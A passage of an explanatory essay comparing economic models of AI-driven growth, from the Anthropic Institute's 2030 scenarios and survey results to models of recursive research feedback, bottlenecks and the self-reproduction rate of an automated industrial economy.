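In the substantial scenario, AI can affect 30 percent of work, and people use it for 40 percent of that. AI is therefore used for 12 percent of all work, and it makes that work 57 percent more productive. Total factor productivity rises by about 3 percent.

AI does three quarters of those instances by itself, which removes 9 percent of people's work. New tasks replace a quarter of the loss, so people have about 7 percent less work at the old level of output. Firms need computers and other capital to do the automated work. Their demand raises the yearly return on capital from 6.5 to 7 percent, and the higher return brings in 13.8 percent more capital.

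That extra capital adds about 5.5 points to GDP, more than the 3 points from improved technology (TFP). Higher unemployment subtracts half a point, and together these effects compound to an 8.3 percent increase. If capital were available without limit at the old return, GDP would be 10 percent higher, and the average wage would be 5.6 percent higher instead of 2.1 percent.

By 2030, 25 of every 1,000 workers have lost jobs in cognitive work. Eighteen of them have found jobs in other occupations, and seven still need to move. Demand for workers in the other occupations has grown with the economy, so pay in those occupations has risen by 5.9 percent, while pay for cognitive work has stayed almost level.

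### Who gains in the extreme scenario

In the extreme scenario, growth is 15.4 percent, but workers' total income is only 0.5 percent higher than it would have been without AI, while income from capital is 81 percent higher. Korinek and colleagues calculate that keeping cognitive workers' income at its no-AI level would take transfers worth about 9 percent of GDP, close to what Social Security and Medicare cost together. Everyone else would still be more than 20 percent better off. The researchers note that no government has responded on that scale to technological change.

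These results depend on the frictions as well as on AI. If capital responded only a third as strongly to its rental price, GDP in the extreme scenario would be 21 percent higher instead of 32, and the average wage would be 9 percent lower than without AI. If unlimited capital were available at the old return, GDP would be 43 percent higher and the average wage 30 percent higher. Economists have measured the elasticity of capital with respect to its rental price poorly, and all the scenarios use the same value for it.

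In the extreme scenario, how quickly wages adjust determines whether cognitive workers mainly lose pay or jobs. With fully flexible wages, their pay falls 42 percent below its no-AI level, but only 2.6 percent of them are unemployed. With very rigid wages, their pay is 2.8 percent above that level, but 24 percent are unemployed. GDP is 37 percent above its no-AI level with fully flexible wages and 29 percent above it with very rigid ones, so the growth result depends less on wage flexibility than the forecast of mass unemployment does.

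### What Americans expect

In August 2026 the polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults for Korinek and colleagues. It asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, how much people would use it, how much time it would save, whether it would work alone, and how long a displaced worker would need to find a job in a new occupation.

Opinions varied widely. Twenty-four percent thought AI could already build and maintain a working software product, and 27 percent thought it never would. Thirty-nine percent expected AI to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030, and 40 percent said it never would. The median respondent expected AI to handle six of the eight tasks by 2030, but expected people to use it for only 40 percent of the work it could do. About 30 percent expected AI to save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49 percent expected it to at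 least halve the time.

Nobody in the survey forecast GDP. Korinek and colleagues put each person's answers into their model and found a median gain of 8.6 percent by 2030, with the middle half of the results between 3 and 19 percent. The median unemployment rate was 4.6 percent. These figures use only the 3,259 people who answered every question about 2030. (Anthropic's web page rounds the results less carefully, to 10 percent for GDP and around 5 percent for unemployment.)

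The close match with the substantial scenario is weaker support than it seems. The survey didn't cover several of the model's settings, such as the number of new tasks and the supply of capital, so these kept their values from the substantial scenario. The result also depends heavily on which survey question is used. The list of eight tasks implied that AI would be able to do 71 percent of cognitive work by 2030. But when cognitive workers estimated what share of their own working hours went to tasks AI could do by then, the median answer was 27 percent. That answer would put the share of all work that AI can affect at about 17 percent, below even the modest scenario.

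### Reviewers' objections

Anthropic showed a draft to economists including Acemoglu, Moll and Tonetti, and changed the model in response to some of their comments. For example, wages in the two groups of occupations can now diverge. Anthropic also published a list of criticisms it has not yet dealt with, without saying who made them.

Some reviewers doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink. The model assumes they will, because with a σ of 0.5, customers buy only a little more of a service when AI makes it cheaper. If demand for software grew faster than its price fell, firms could hire more programmers even while AI wrote most of the code. Other reviewers thought the extreme scenario was a thought experiment, or that the modest one understated effects of AI that are already visible. The model also leaves out the extra demand from the data-centre boom.

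More than one reviewer said the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress. This objection matters most for a singularity.

### Why the results differ so much

The two models' results differ mostly because they make different assumptions about which tasks AI can do and what the economy can do with its extra output. The elasticity of substitution explains little of the gap, because it is 0.6 in one model and 0.5 in the other.

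| | GATE | Anthropic Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Economy and period | World, several decades | US, to 2030 |
| Work that AI can eventually do | All of it | Cognitive work only |
| Pace of automation | Depends on investment in compute | Set by the user |
| Capital | Compute and ordinary capital are separate | One kind |
| Who decides on investment | A planner who looks decades ahead | Owners of capital respond to its current return |
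| Effect of AI on research | Better chips and software, up to a ceiling | Slightly faster growth of general knowledge |

Neither model includes robots, but the omission has opposite effects. GATE assumes that enough computing will eventually automate physical work too, such as rewiring a house, without anyone building robots to do it. This makes the final stages of automation too easy. The Anthropic Institute's model assumes that humans will keep doing physical work however good AI becomes. That is reasonable until 2030 but would become less so over a longer period, which Korinek and colleagues give as the main reason for ending their scenarios there.

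The need for physical work also limits output. Suppose AI did all cognitive work at no cost, every displaced worker found a job in the other occupations, and unlimited capital were available at today's rate of return. With σ at 0.5, the Anthropic Institute's equations give output per worker about seven times its no-AI level. If growth continued at the extreme scenario's 2030 rate, the economy would reach that limit in about 13 years. In this model, growth of 15 percent is therefore part of a large one-time gain, even though growth is accelerating in 2030.

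GATE's planner can respond to higher output by buying more compute, which automates more tasks and raises output again. In the Anthropic Institute's model, the user sets AI's 2030 capability in advance, and higher output does not change it. Anthropic says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. The model does not simulate self-improvement, so a user who expects it has to enter its effects as higher capability and productivity.

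Research responds only weakly to output. It receives a set share of GDP, so when AI makes GDP 32 percent higher, research spending is also 32 percent higher. General knowledge then grows by 2.02 percent a year instead of 1.67 percent. Most of the increase comes just before 2030, so the stock of knowledge is only 0.6 percent higher by then. The added knowledge makes people more productive at everything they do but does not automate any tasks.

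Korinek and colleagues say that their model cannot generate a singularity for this reason, and that its effects on innovation are probably a lower bound. They contrast it with the model by Davidson and co-authors, who include Korinek, in which research feedback is explosive.

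## Davidson and co-authors' model of linked research fields

In the Anthropic Institute's model, a richer economy speeds up research only slightly. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) build their model around the effect of a richer economy on research. Research takes place in linked fields, such as software, hardware and general research, and progress in one makes research in the others more productive. In their simulation, automating all software research and 5 percent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years.

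### Explosion in a single field

The argument is easiest to follow for software alone. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work an AI does with a given amount of computing. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the standard equation of semi-endogenous growth theory:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

L is research labour and δ is a constant. λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β is above zero, because each advance makes the next one harder to find. If L is a fixed number of people, the growth rate of A falls as A rises.

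Now suppose AI does the research. The labour it supplies is the amount of computing, C, times its efficiency, so L = C·A. Substituting this and dividing by A gives the growth rate of software efficiency:

δ·C^λ·A^(λ−β)

The exponent λ − β plays the same role as φ in the one-line equation for technology. Even with a fixed stock of chips, growth accelerates if λ is larger than β, which means the return to research, λ/β, is above 1. A return of 1.2 means 1 percent more research effort eventually makes software 1.2 percent more efficient. The same chips then supply 1.2 percent more AI research, so each round of progress is larger than the last.

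The singularity arrives after 1/((λ − β)·g) years, where g is the growth rate when AI takes over the research. If software efficiency triples every year, g is about 1.1, and the singularity is six years away if λ − β is 0.15 or 18 years away if it is 0.05. The date depends on a small difference between two numbers that are hard to measure.

Ord points out that the equation describes a growing supply of AI labour, not more intelligent AI. Since AI could also work on raising its own intelligence, he regards such models as something of a lower bound.

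### The condition for several fields

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, restate Davidson and colleagues' general condition using a table of numbers, M. Applied to research fields, the entry in row i and column j is the percentage by which yearly advances in field i increase when technology in field j improves by 1 percent. Growth explodes if

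ρ(M) > 1,

where ρ(M) is the table's dominant eigenvalue, a single number that measures how strongly a gain feeds back after passing through all the links.

Suppose 1 percent better software increases yearly advances in software by 0.9 percent, and 1 percent better hardware increases yearly advances in hardware by 0.8 percent. Alone, each field's growth would slow down, because its advances grow more slowly than its technology. But suppose 1 percent better hardware also increases advances in software by 0.2 percent, and 1 percent better software increases advances in hardware by 0.3 percent. The matrix of these four effects then has a dominant eigenvalue of 1.1, which is above 1, so growth in both fields explodes.

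For two fields that would each slow down alone, the condition simplifies. The product of the two cross-links must exceed the product of the two shortfalls from 1. Here the condition holds, because the cross-links multiply to 0.06 (0.2 × 0.3) and the shortfalls to 0.02 (0.1 × 0.2). If software were at 0.99 instead of 0.9, its shortfall would be 0.01, and the cross-links would only need to multiply to more than 0.002. When one field is close to the threshold, weak links to the rest of the economy can therefore push it past the threshold.

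### The technological loop and the economic loop

Davidson and colleagues distinguish two feedback loops through which automated research can overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In the technological loop, progress in one research field helps others. For example, better software makes it possible to run more AI researchers, who improve software, chips and other technology. In the economic loop, better technology raises output, and the economy spends part of the extra output on more research.

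In a version that Cunningham and colleagues work out for AI, growth explodes if the strengths of the loops add up to more than 1. The strengths of both economic loops are proportional to AI's effect on output. Suppose the technological loop has a strength of 0.6 and the economic loops together have 0.3. The total is 0.9, so growth does not explode. If AI's effect on output doubles, the economic loops rise to 0.6 and the total to 1.2, so growth explodes. Growth can also explode if AI never improves an algorithm, as long as the economic loops alone add up to more than 1.

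"Output" here can also mean one company's revenue. A company whose models improve can sell more, buy more chips and train better models, long before national statistics show any effect. Cunningham and colleagues think this is already happening, although AI companies have funded most of their spending with investors' money instead of revenue. Cunningham and colleagues expect the loops through the wider economy to be slower than the loop through software.

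### What the six-year result depends on

Davidson and colleagues calibrate their simulation to trends in AI progress. The simulation assumes that software research is fully automated, so the six years are not an estimate of when that automation will happen.

Whether the technological loop can sustain itself depends most on the return to research. If past growth was steady, economists can estimate this return by dividing the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research effort. Davidson and colleagues estimate that AI companies' staff has grown roughly 140 percent a year since the release of ChatGPT. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of efficiency growth, some of which cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of general data. Dividing these estimates by staff growth gives a wide range of returns.

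| What the estimate of software progress covers | Efficiency gain per year | Return to research |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times | 0.46 |
| Pretraining at the largest scale | 2.5 times | 1.05 |
| Pretraining of language models, 2024 estimate | 3 times | 1.25 |
| All of AI development, 2025 estimate | 3.5 times | 1.43 |
| All of AI development, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.63 |

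Most of these returns are above 1, but they count only staff as research effort. AI companies have also been adding chips for experiments at a similar or faster rate. Cunningham and colleagues therefore assume that total effort has tripled every year. With efficiency also tripling, they get a return of exactly 1.

The difference between small and large models in the table suggests another problem. If new algorithms mainly help large training runs, automated researchers could discover excellent algorithms that nobody has enough chips to use. A software explosion would then stall until hardware caught up.

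A further difficulty for the singularity is that, as Ord shows, a slightly different equation for research gives growth that accelerates forever but stays finite, as in a Type I explosion. If dA/dt equals A·log(A) and A starts at 10, it passes 500 after one unit of time, 20 million after two and 10²⁰ after three.

Ord also shows that a singularity requires the time for one trip around the feedback loop to shrink towards zero. Suppose the first generation of AI takes 12 months to build its successor, the next takes six, and the time keeps halving. Infinitely many generations would then fit into two years. But if each generation takes at least one month, because training runs and experiments need time, at most 12 generations fit into each later year. Progress could still be extremely fast, but not infinite. A six-year singularity is therefore best read as six years of acceleration towards the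 minimum time per generation.

Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not overturn the result if task automation advances fast enough. Other economists have studied that condition in more detail.

### Bottlenecks inside research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) applies the weak-link argument to research. (He is an economist at Northwestern University, not the Charles Jones who built the model of essential tasks.) He asks how much AI could speed up a laboratory's progress on the same budget. The answer depends on the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks hold back progress.

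In his main example, machines of all kinds, from microscopes to computers, already do half of research tasks and receive a third of research spending. The elasticity of substitution, σ, between tasks is 0.5. (Jones writes this as θ = −1.) Progress then becomes

1 / ((2 − h)/(3·√m) + 2h/3)²

times faster, where h is the fraction of today's human tasks that people still do and m is how many times more productive machines become.

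| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Machines no better than today | 10 times better | 100 times better | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.4 | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 80% | 1.9 | 9.6 | 27 | 56 |
| 90% | 2.0 | 14 | 59 | 225 |
| All | 2.25 | 22.5 | 225 | no limit |

If machines became infinitely capable but took over no new tasks, the rate of progress would only slightly more than double. For progress to become ten times faster, AI would have to take over just over half of the tasks humans do, however capable it was. Full automation by machines no better than today's would make progress only 2.25 times faster.

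Cancer drug design illustrates these limits. Researchers identify a mutation, determine the shape of the protein it affects, and look for a compound that disrupts that protein. They then test the compound in cells, animals and people. Suppose AI becomes infinitely good at 40 percent of the human tasks, mostly design and analysis, and at half of what machines do. People, laboratory equipment and buildings are still needed for everything else. Under the same equations, progress would then be about three times faster. Jones notes that AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts protein structures, greatly improved one important step without greatly speeding up drug design as a whole.

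In pure mathematics, by contrast, the formula implies that progress would be 900 times faster if AI did all the machine work and 95 percent of the human work with unlimited productivity.

Jones chooses a low elasticity for several reasons. He and Mohammad Ahmadpoor estimated it for hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found a median of about 0.5. Their study measured how team members' abilities combine, so it is only indirect evidence about people and machines. He also observes that a computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced nearly that fast.

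Bottlenecks can also occur within each field, where slow steps limit progress, and across the economy, where slow fields limit growth. Much faster progress in software would raise output only modestly if medicine, construction and energy improved at their usual pace.

Jones's table shows immediate gains and includes no feedback from progress to research budgets. If ideas get harder to find, the gain in growth shrinks over time. But he thinks AI can matter without making progress ten times faster. Raising productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year would bring living standards to about 50 times their starting level after 150 years.

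### Efficiency and capability must both improve

Jones chooses the share of tasks that AI takes over, while Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lets that share grow as AI advances. In his model, capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much of that work it does with a given amount of computing. He finds that AI progress can accelerate by itself, with a fixed number of chips and researchers, only if capability and efficiency both improve fast enough.

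Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and AI equivalent to another 10,000, AI can do half of the research tasks, and σ between tasks is 0.5. According to Tadepalli's formula, the company gets as much done as about 3,600 researchers who could do every task. Unlimited AI efficiency would raise this only to 4,000, because people would still have to do the other half of the tasks. If AI could do every task, with no gain in efficiency, the figure would be 11,000, the total number of human and AI workers, because the same chips would have to cover more tasks. If AI became ten times as efficient and could do 90 percent of the tasks, the figure would be about 55,000.

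Over time, each kind of improvement has to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas:

- **Efficiency:** λη/β > 1
- **Capability:** λμ/((1 − σ)β) > 1

A 1 percent improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η percent and reduces the share of tasks that only people can do by μ percent. The smaller of η and μ determines whether progress accelerates. Acceleration never requires full automation, provided that the human-only share keeps shrinking quickly enough.

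Tadepalli estimates an efficiency return of 1.07. The computing needed for a given result has been falling by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the number of staff at leading AI companies has grown slightly more slowly. Other published estimates of the return to software research range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

Tadepalli's estimate for capability is much higher, at 3.45. He bases it on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a 50 percent success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. This horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 percent of its growth to software and the rest to more computing power. From the lengths of 96 test tasks, he estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before.

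These figures imply that better software alone removes more than two thirds of the remaining human work every year. That seems too fast for research as a whole, because METR's tasks are self-contained and come with a way to score the result. It is harder to design such a test for choosing a promising question or noticing that an experiment has measured the wrong thing.

To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges reflect disagreements in published research about past AI development. Efficiency had the lower return in 80 percent of the draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together. An explosion occurred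 in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

The model covers only the replacement of human thinking by AI. It leaves out researchers' need for chips for training and experiments, and this need could stop an explosion even if both conditions held.

### Whether compute can replace researchers

Automated researchers still have to test their ideas. In 2024 about 90 percent of OpenAI's research computing went into experiments and 10 percent into final training runs, according to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Adding many automated researchers would greatly speed up progress if good ideas can substitute for experiments, but if every idea needs its own large experiment, most of the new researchers would be waiting for chips.

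Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this by comparing how AI companies divided their spending as the relative prices of researchers and computing changed. Their elasticity estimates range from zero, where extra researchers are useless without more chips, to values at which the two replace each other easily. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing, or at least asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of each.

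### Evidence from AI's own research

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with research whose results are easy to check. Test results that AI companies published in 2026 fit this pattern. Recent models generally beat people at optimisation problems, where the aim is to improve a measurable result, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours. But the models solve few complex debugging problems. The test questions, however, differ from the problems that come up in training a real AI system.

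The evidence on whole research projects is also mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Chenglei Si and co-authors in which AI's ideas for AI research received high ratings compared with human ones. They also cite Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, who found that AI working alone was weak at judging which ideas are worth pursuing and at carrying them out. These findings give little support to the assumption that AI can already do all software research.

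AI companies also publish figures about their own research. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Both companies have an interest in showing that their models are useful, but the direction of change is clear.

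Cunningham and colleagues use such evidence to test whether the loop can sustain itself. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score. If the return to research is 1, progress accelerates by itself when each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15 percent. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, after a rise of 16 points since February 2025. That is about 9 percent a point, a little over half of what the loop would need to sustain itself.

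Staff probably overestimate their own gains. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 percent per point over the same 16 points. But an average over all 16 points doesn't show whether gains have recently increased. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last nine points, the loop would already have reached the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger and do not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

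Acceleration could also be temporary. If training an AI involves two processes that cost the same, making one free only halves the total cost. Acceleration may also be limited to work that is easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. AI could then become far better at improving its own algorithms without becoming much better at nursing or running a company, and economic growth would barely change.

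### Growth through data instead of research

*Data-Driven Automation* models a feedback loop that works without researchers. Performing a task creates data as a by-product, as when a self-driving car records its trips. A machine's productivity at a task is proportional to D^η, where D is the data collected so far and η is between 0 and 1, so each extra piece of data helps less than the one before. Because data never wears out in the model, machines keep improving and gradually become cheaper than people at more tasks.

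If the number of machines is fixed, people's share of tasks eventually shrinks in proportion to t^(−η/(1−η)), where t is time. If η is 0.2, that share halves each time t becomes 16 times as large.

The result changes once the economy can build more machines. A simplified case, in which machines already do nearly everything and do not wear out, shows why. Output is K·D^η, where K is the stock of machines. If the economy invests a share s of its output, K is roughly s times all past output. D grows with past output too, so K is about s·D, and

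dD/dt = s·D^(1+η).

This is the one-line equation with φ equal to η, so any η above zero leads to a singularity. The full model gives the same result even if machines wear out quickly. But the singularity need not come soon. If η is 0.2 and data initially grows by 2 percent a year, the simplified equation reaches infinity after 250 years.

Data from one task can also help with others. If data from each task helps with every other, directly or through intermediate tasks, machines eventually take over all of them. But very fast improvement in one group of tasks can delay automation elsewhere. For example, if software improves mainly through its own data, it becomes so productive that investors keep putting machines there instead of in the rest of the economy.

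### Why this model explodes soon

Davidson and colleagues get a short timeline by combining assumptions that the weak-link models do not share. The clearest comparison is between fully automated software research and the slow calibration of Jones and Tonetti's model, in which automating production also gradually automates research.

| | Fully automated software research | Jones and Tonetti's slow calibration |
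|---|---|---|
| Starting growth | Efficiency roughly triples every year | Income per person grows by 2% a year |
| Gain in technology from 1% more research | About 1% | One third of 1% |
| Research tasks left to people | None | A share that shrinks slowly |
| How progress adds research effort | Better software runs more AI on existing chips | Higher output pays for more research |

The date of the singularity depends most on the starting growth rate. With λ − β at 0.15, the single-field equation reaches infinity after six years if software efficiency starts out tripling every year, and after more than 300 years if growth starts at 2 percent a year. Software also needs less additional feedback to pass the threshold, because its return to research is already close to 1.

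Assuming that AI does all software research removes the weak links from the field where progress is fastest. This assumption matters because, in Benjamin Jones's formula, halving the share of tasks left to people makes research four times faster when σ is 0.5 and machine productivity is unlimited. If that share keeps halving every year or two, the limit on progress keeps rising and an explosion remains possible, as Tadepalli finds. The limit stops rising if the share stops falling.

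If people keep doing 3 percent of their current research tasks forever, then under the formula, research can become at most 2,500 times faster. Across the whole economy, 1 percent more research effort eventually raises total factor productivity by about 0.32 percent, so a permanent 2,500-fold increase in effort would raise productivity about 12-fold. Growth would be very fast for a while and then slow down again.

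## How fast an automated economy could build more of itself

Davidson and colleagues' model explodes because research improves the technology that does the research. An economy could also grow very fast without new technology if machines did all the work, including building more machines. The aggregate models represent this with a single number, how many machines one machine can build in a year. In *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of online essays, Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the funder Coefficient Giving, uses official statistics to calculate how fast such an economy could grow. He finds that a fully automated economy using today's production methods could double about once a year.

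### Materials used up and machines in place

The calculation needs two tables. Table A, which comes from the government's input-output table, gives the materials an industry uses up for each dollar of its output. Table B gives the machines and buildings the industry must have in place for each dollar of yearly output. For example, a steelworks' ore belongs in Table A and its furnace in Table B.

If the economy reinvests everything and all industries grow at the same rate, the tables must satisfy

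x = Ax + (g + d)Bx.

Here x lists the output of each industry, g is the growth rate and d is the fraction of equipment that wears out each year. All output goes to materials for other production (Ax), replacements for worn-out equipment (dBx) and additional equipment (gBx), with nothing left for workers or consumers.

Take an economy that makes only steel and machines. A dollar of steel uses up 20 cents of steel, and a dollar of machines uses up 40 cents of steel. Each dollar of yearly output needs $2 of machines in place at the steelworks and $1 at the machine factory. A tenth of all machines wear out each year. With s for steel output and m for machine output, the balance equation becomes

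s = 0.2s + 0.4m

m = (g + 0.1)·(2s + m).

The first line gives s = 0.5m, and substituting this into the second gives g = 0.4. If the economy makes $100 of machines a year, it needs $50 of steel and has $200 of machines in place. Of the new machines, $20 replace worn-out ones and the other $80 expand the stock by 40 percent. At that rate, compounded continuously, the economy doubles in 1.7 years.

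If the same machines ran twice as many hours and lasted just as long, the economy would need only $100 of them. Replacement would take $10, and growth would rise to 90 percent. The Stanford tracker's network-adjusted capital share leaves out table B, so it can show whether a production loop needs people but not how fast the loop could grow.

With hundreds of industries, the growth rate comes from a dominant eigenvalue, as in Davidson and colleagues' condition for an explosion. The method, which the mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the 1930s, also gives the mix of industries that can sustain the fastest growth. In the example, an economy with that mix produces $2 worth of machines for every $1 worth of steel.

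### The result for the US economy

Binder uses 2017 data on 398 US industries and about $34 trillion of equipment and structures, including roads, water systems and public power plants. Each type of asset wears out at its own rate, typically 10 to 20 percent a year for equipment and 2 to 4 percent for structures.

Binder counts robots and computers as extra equipment. He assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and works around the clock, replacing about four full-time workers. At $30 an hour, it does $260,000 of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. Humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, so he is assuming mass production on the scale of the car industry. A server that costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, supplies the thinking for about 130 workers.

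The table below shows how many months the economy takes to double. Each row adds a cost or delay to the row above.

| | Today's operating hours | Staffed around the clock | No downtime at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computers replace labour | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Mining needs twice as much equipment | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| New equipment and buildings take time to install | 18 | 14 | 9 |
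| People consume part of the output | 36 | 26 | 15 |

The middle column still allows for maintenance and for equipment to cool. Binder expects a robot economy to fall somewhere between the middle and right-hand columns. The result is not very sensitive to the price of robots. With round-the-clock operation, the doubling time in the second row rises from 11 to 18 months if robots and computing cost ten times as much.

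Coarser data for 16 rich countries give doubling times from about one year in France to 1.8 years in Germany, assuming free labour and today's operating hours. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar also estimated a doubling time of about a year, and Hanson's 2001 model gave 18 months. All these estimates assume full automation, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. It does suggest that once labour is no longer a constraint, the doubling time depends little on which rich country's factory data is used.

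### Construction time, mines and power

Delays matter more in a fast-growing economy. If the economy grows at rate g, a machine that spends L years in transit or under construction effectively costs e^(gL) times as much, because the resources tied up in it could have been used for growth in the meantime. In the two-industry example, a half-year delay between making a machine and using it lowers growth from 40 to about 32 percent, and a two-year delay lowers it to 22 percent.

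Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. Materials wait an average of about half the construction time before the factory is finished, since some arrive only near the end. Binder's main estimate assumes an average wait of six months for structures and one month for equipment. Without the extra mining equipment, these waits give a doubling time of about 13 months. Waits of two years for structures and six months for equipment would raise it to 18 months.

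Binder estimates that having to mine poorer ores of all kinds would take only about 2 percentage points off a growth rate of 79 percent a year. Copper is one of the harder cases. The average ore contained 2 percent copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5 percent today. In an economy five times larger, miners would be using ore with 0.25 percent copper and would need twice as much equipment per tonne of copper. In one ten times larger, they would need about 3.3 times as much and would be approaching the point where most copper is locked inside ordinary rock. But factories could switch much of their wiring to aluminium, which is far more plentiful.

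Energy is a bigger problem. Building enough capital for an economy four times today's size would use up most of the remaining oil, and burning coal on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Excluding construction delays, switching entirely to solar power with four hours of battery storage raises the doubling time from 11 to 18 months, even at the costs projected for 2030. Switching to nuclear power raises it to 17 months. The solar figure is optimistic because four hours of storage would not keep a factory running through the night.

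The main table includes only a small part of this delay. Its mining row adds about one month to the doubling time, while a full switch to solar adds eight. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects an economy that gives up fossil fuels to have a doubling time closer to two years than one. If such an economy reinvested only half its output, it would double every three to four years, or grow by roughly 19 to 26 percent a year. That range is a better guide than the headline figure to the growth today's methods could sustain.

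### Better methods and older ones

Factories today suit an economy where workers are expensive and capital is cheap. The third part of the series examines what would happen if that changed, considering only methods that exist now or existed in the past.

| Methods | Time to double |
|---|---|
| Today's methods | about 12 months |
| Without offices, canteens, driver's cabs and other things that serve workers | 9 months |
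| Also with better-run plants, cheaper short-lived equipment and more labour per machine | 6 to 7 months |
| The best available mix of methods from five years between 1947 and 2017, with most of these changes | about 5 months |

All four rows assume round-the-clock operation and construction as fast as the best current projects. The most certain gain comes from removing facilities and functions that serve workers, such as payroll offices, because a factory without people doesn't need them. Better management adds less. The best tenth of plants in a typical manufacturing industry produce at least 50 percent more than average from the same inputs, but Binder assumes AI could close only a third of this gap, because the rest reflects location, pricing and errors in the data.

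Fast growth makes short-lived equipment more attractive. If the economy doubles every year, it will be a billion times larger by the time a 30-year machine wears out, so most of the machine's life is worth almost nothing. A cheaper machine that lasts five years would be a better investment. Binder took the limits for each type of equipment from estimates by the AI model Claude that were not based on measurements, so how much cheaper the machine could be is uncertain.

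The most surprising result is that the self-reproduction rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947. Over that time, industry has replaced workers with machines, which raises output per worker but also raises the capital needed to produce each tonne of steel. Once robots do the work for about 8 percent of a human wage, a 1947 steelworks with little equipment, and robots in place of its fifty workers, may be the better design.

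But products have changed too. A machine tool from 1947 is not the same product as one made today, although a kilowatt-hour is. Binder could match only 97 of the 398 products with older versions, and the robots and chips always have to be made with the 2017 methods. The five-month figure therefore depends on comparisons that get less reliable as more products are included.

### How fast energy could reproduce itself

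The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* no longer limits the economy to existing methods, and looks for the industry that limits growth most. It compares industries by payback time, which is how long an industry takes to produce as much of its own product as goes into replacing its equipment, including everything that suppliers use. An economy's growth rate cannot exceed 1 divided by its longest payback time.

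US machine shops would pay back their cost in 19 days, which helps explain why Hanson, who reasoned from machine shops and 3D printers, arrived at an economy that doubles every month. But a machine shop also needs a building, electricity, metal and lorries, and the whole economy would take about seven months to double under the same assumptions. Solar power at current costs has a payback time of 1.6 years, and relying on it would lengthen the economy's doubling time to 17 months.

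Binder then designs a solar system meant to last one year instead of 25. It uses very thin panels made with perovskite, a light-absorbing material that manufacturers do not yet use widely. With storage and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system takes about ten days to generate as much energy as was used to make its materials. If this were the only limit, energy supply could double every week. Counting the energy needed to build the factories raises the doubling time to 13 days, and allowing for construction and processing time raises it to 16.

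These figures apply only to energy, and the two-week doubling time is a bound based on a design that exists only on paper. Even with free energy, an economy using current methods would grow at most 30 percent faster, because steel and machine tools would limit growth. Robots and chips have much longer supply chains than solar panels, and Binder acknowledges that they could be tighter limits and are harder to analyse from physics.

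### Starting from today's economy

The US does not have the right mix of industries for fast growth. For the fastest growth, machinery would have to rise from 1.1 percent of output today to 17 percent, and construction from 4.7 percent to nearly 20 percent. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this change.

In a simple version, an automated sector reinvests all its output and also receives a fraction of GDP from outside. Total output doubles in roughly five years if that fraction is 13 percent, about what the US now invests in physical capital, and in about twelve years if it is 0.1 percent. Cutting outside investment 130-fold adds only seven years because the automated sector soon produces far more capital than it gets from outside.

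The full version tracks 71 industries and keeps people's consumption at or above today's level. A planner chooses where to invest. The output of electricity and other utilities stands in for the size of the economy, because everything needs energy. With factories running around the clock and no construction delays, utility output doubles in 2.4 years. With a half-year construction delay and half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3.

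| Conditions | First doubling of utilities |
|---|---|
| No delays, nearly all growth reinvested | 2.4 years |
| Half-year delay, 50% of output reinvested | 4.3 years |
| One-year delay, 30% of output reinvested | 6.7 years |

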